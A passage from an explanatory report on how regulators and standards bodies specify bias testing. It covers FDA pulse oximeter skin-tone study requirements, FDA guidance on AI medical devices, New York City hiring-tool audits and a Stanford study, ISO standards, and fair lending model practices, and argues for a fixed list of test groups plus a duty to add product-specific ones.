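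In 2013 the FDA recommended testing at least 10 people, including at least two with dark skin, according to MedTech Dive. Two people cannot show much, and the trade magazine Sleep Review reports that few manufacturers test for skin tone bias. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft from January 2025, recommends a much larger study:

- at least 150 healthy adults
- at least 25% of them in each of three groups on the Monk skin tone scale (tones 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10)
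- at least 40% men and 40% women in each group
- at least 3,000 pairs of readings, each comparing the oximeter with a blood sample

With 150 people, the smallest group allowed has 38, of whom at least 16 must be women.

A manufacturer could fill the darkest group with people of tone 8 and test nobody darker, just as the sign language team could film every "dim" clip at 90 lux. To guard against this, the FDA also has testers measure the colour of each person's forehead with a device and convert the result into an angle that gets lower as skin gets darker. At least half of the darkest group must have an angle of −50° or below.

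The FDA also limits how much of the data can come from a few people. Each person should contribute between 17 and 30 pairs of readings, so 3,000 pairs need at least 100 people. Testers lower the volunteers' oxygen, and at least 30% of the pairs should fall in each of three ranges of blood oxygen, from 70% to 100%. Differences by skin tone are most apparent at low oxygen levels, so a test of healthy people breathing normally could miss them.

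#### How an oximeter passes

The oximeter's typical error over all participants must be less than 3 percentage points. The tester also calculates the average error, the oximeter's reading minus the true value, for each skin tone group. The averages of any two groups must differ by less than 1.5 points when blood oxygen is above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points when it is from 70% to 85%.

The manufacturer has to show this with 95% confidence. For example, a measured difference of 1.1 points at high oxygen levels would fail if its 95% interval ran from 0.6 to 1.6.

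This is equivalence testing, so recruiting fewer people makes it harder to pass, whereas in the British police test it made passing easier. The FDA recommends at least 80% power and wants manufacturers to account for everyone who enrolled, including those with missing or invalid readings.

#### What the oximeter study can miss

The quotas ensure that the test includes some women with dark skin, but the pass criteria compare results only by skin tone. Among people with dark skin, an oximeter could be accurate for men and inaccurate for women, and still pass if the average for the whole group was good enough.

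Weak blood flow is a bigger gap. In 2022 the FDA's expert panel said that factors such as weak blood flow explained part of the difference between patients with light and dark skin. The FDA suggests a bench test with a simulator for oximeters labeled for use with weak blood flow, but it notes in the same draft that simulators are unsuitable for judging how accurately an oximeter measures oxygen. The main study uses healthy adults, and no quota requires any of them to have both dark skin and weak blood flow. The sign language team's missing cell for older signers in dim light was the same kind of gap.

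The draft also recommends leaving out people with uneven skin tone. For products meant for children under 12, it recommends extra blood samples from children because small fingers and feet change how a sensor fits.

*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* reports tests of 34 oximeters, each on at least 24 people. Of the 34, 28 met a 2017 international standard, 22 met the FDA's stricter 2013 accuracy limit, and only 21 met the combined limits on accuracy and on differences between skin tones that the researchers expected in a new international standard. A buyer told only that an oximeter "meets the standard" therefore needs to know which standard. With 24 people, a quarter of them dark-skinned, each result for dark skin could rest on as few as six people.

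Michael Lipnick and other specialists called the FDA's draft pulse oximeter guidelines a great step forward but warned that they could have unintended consequences if not refined, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. They also noted that the first reports of problems with the devices on darker skin appeared nearly 40 years ago.

### The FDA on AI-enabled devices

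In January 2025 the FDA published a second draft, on medical devices that use AI. It covers devices from X-ray software to heart monitors, so it could not set a single list of groups or number of patients. It recommends reporting results for relevant subgroups, such as age, sex, race or severity of disease. Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, told MedTech Dive that makers must train such software on data that reflect the patients it is meant for, and should validate it in those patients too.

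Neither draft was final by October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA put the AI draft among its top priorities for the year ahead and the oximeter draft in its second tier. Even final guidance would recommend methods rather than require them, so a manufacturer could propose another. Most manufacturers will probably follow the recommendations, because the FDA decides whether they can sell the product.

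### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Local Law 144 requires employers in New York City that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, and to publish a summary. The city's rules fix both the categories and the calculation. The auditor works out the share of applicants the tool selects in each category, then divides by the share for the most selected category:

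impact ratio = selection rate for the category ÷ highest selection rate of any category

If the tool selects 40% of white men and 30% of Asian women, the ratio for Asian women is 0.75. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median.

The auditor does this for each sex, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the 14 combinations of the two. Requiring combinations is a strength, as the British police test showed. But the law does not require an audit by age or disability. It also sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

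An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and publish the category's size and selection rate. The 2% rule is a poor way to decide whether a group is too small to test. In an audit of 200,000 applicants, a category with 3,900 people falls below 2%, even though it has about nine times the 430 people needed to detect a drop from 95% to 90%. In an audit of 500, a category with 10 people reaches 2% and must be included, even though 10 people are too few to tell much about the group. A rule based on the number of people and the width of the confidence interval would work better.

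#### The Stanford study

*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a Stanford study of 4 million job applications screened by one company's software. The applications came from 3.4 million people and were for 1,700 positions. Earlier research averaged results over all the positions that a vendor's software screened for, but the Stanford researchers looked at each position separately.

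Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline from US employment law, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The study found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for a position where the software failed this test for their group. If the software had selected applicants from these groups at the same rate as those from the most favoured group, about 40,000 more applications would have gone forward.

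The invented figures below show how averages can hide this. Each group sends 1,000 applications for each job.

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 400 (40%) | 300 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Finance jobs | 300 (30%) | 400 (40%) | 0.75 |
| Both | 700 (35%) | 700 (35%) | 1.00 |

The software fails the four-fifths rule for both jobs but gets a perfect score overall. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Dunham that this was roughly the pattern they found. A Local Law 144 audit could miss it because the rules do not require auditors to treat the job as a test factor and report results for each job separately.

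The 26% is the share of Black applicants who applied for an affected position, not the share the software wrongly rejected. Some positions may also count as affected only by chance, because the four-fifths rule doesn't adjust for sample size. If the software selected 30% of every group in the long run, it would still select four or fewer of the 20 Black applicants for a position about 24% of the time. That rate of 20% or less would fail the rule if the rate for white applicants were 30%. An auditor who splits results by position therefore also needs a significance test. Chance failures are much less likely in positions with hundreds of applicants from each group, and a study this large probably includes many of those.

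A lawsuit against Workday, a large maker of hiring software, shows what an audit can miss when it covers only a few categories. Derek Mobley, who applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software, alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. A Local Law 144 audit that found no bias would address only the race claim. The case is still open.

### International standards

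Standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them binding. The FDA's oximeter draft, for example, takes its basic study design from an ISO standard.

ISO/IEC 19795-10, one of the two most relevant standards for AI test plans, was published in 2024 and covers how to report differences between groups in biometric tests. It includes guidance on assigning people to groups and on measuring physical traits such as skin tone. Laboratories that follow it should produce comparable results, but it does not set a maximum acceptable difference between groups.

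ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, the 2025 specification on applying the general software testing standards to AI, bases the choice of tests on the team's own risk assessment. The team may therefore think to test signing speed or loose sleeves, which no general list would contain. It may also overlook these conditions, and the plan can then satisfy the specification while leaving out the people they affect.

Two further ISO/IEC documents deal specifically with bias. TR 24027 (2021) describes where bias comes from and how to measure it, and TS 12791 (2024) covers ways to reduce it in models that classify or predict. A company that follows all four documents is still not automatically presumed to comply with the AI Act. The EU grants that presumption only for standards it has formally adopted for the purpose, and those standards are running late.

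### What fifty years of fair lending law produced

American lenders have had a legal duty not to discriminate for about 50 years, and have used algorithms for most of that time. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers to find out how companies respond to this duty.

Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a team responsible for fair lending, and nearly all said they had to test their models. The product teams in earlier interviews reported far less of this. Lenders usually first rank their models by risk, then check the inputs for anything that reveals race or another protected characteristic, and then test the riskiest models for unequal results. When they find a gap, many search for a model that has a smaller gap and works about as well. Most do this by removing one input at a time and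 retraining, but some build thousands of candidates and choose the fairest whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the best.

Their list of groups, however, is short. The law also protects people by age and other characteristics, but one engineer said that testing of credit models mostly covered race and sex. These were the groups examiners asked about, and firms had little interest in working out how to test the rest because "the regulators are fine with what we're doing".

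Many lenders do not hold data on race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. This became common after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, indicated that it was acceptable. Regulators gave no clear guidance on other points, and practice varied. One lender compared a model's predictions with the past default rates of Black and white borrowers, and considered the model low-risk if it did not widen the gap between them. That check would miss discrimination already reflected in the past rates, for example if Black borrowers had defaulted more because lenders charged them higher interest rates.

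Regulatory examinations mattered more than lawsuits. Regulators examine lenders routinely, whether or not anyone has complained, and interviewees said they worked mainly with these examinations in mind. But the fair lending team only gives advice, so executives can keep a model with a known gap if they decide the legal risk is worth taking. Some modellers also rejected any alternative that was even slightly less accurate.

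Black and colleagues contacted more than 100 people, partly through their own networks, so those who agreed to talk may work at more conscientious firms. The study describes what companies do but does not measure whether borrowers got fairer decisions. Since the interviews, the bureau has changed its main credit rule so that it no longer covers unintentional discrimination, although courts have consistently found that the underlying law prohibits it. If examinations drive the work as strongly as interviewees said, lenders may now do less of it.

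### Fixed categories or a list for each product

Fixed categories make results comparable. An employer choosing between two hiring tools can compare their impact ratios, which would be impossible if one vendor reported by age and the other by region. Inspectors can also enforce fixed categories, because anyone can check whether an oximeter study has 38 people in its darkest skin-tone group, while experts could disagree about whether data are "sufficiently representative". A company that picks its own categories can also leave out the ones on which its product does badly.

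But a general list misses conditions specific to a product. A tester working from race and sex would not think to test left-handed signing, and Local Law 144's categories miss the differences between jobs that the Stanford researchers found. Fixed lists also change slowly. The FDA could write such a precise plan for oximeters because researchers had spent decades establishing that skin tone matters, and nobody has that much evidence about a new AI product. During those decades, patients with dark skin relied on devices that manufacturers had barely tested on people like them.

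The better arrangement is a short compulsory list and a duty to add to it. The law would name a few groups that the test plan for every product of a given type must cover, with a minimum number of people or a maximum width for the confidence interval. The maker would then add the groups and conditions that matter for its own product, and record which ones it considered and left out. The AI Act's duty to identify data gaps could serve as the duty to add to the list once standards explain how to carry it out.

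The lending interviews suggest that the second part will be neglected unless someone checks it. For most uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, providers assess their own compliance before sale, and Black and colleagues found that routine examination is almost absent from recent proposals on algorithmic discrimination. Even without knowing sign language, an examiner could ask why a test plan for a sign language app had no signers over 70, or request the list of factors the team had decided not to test.
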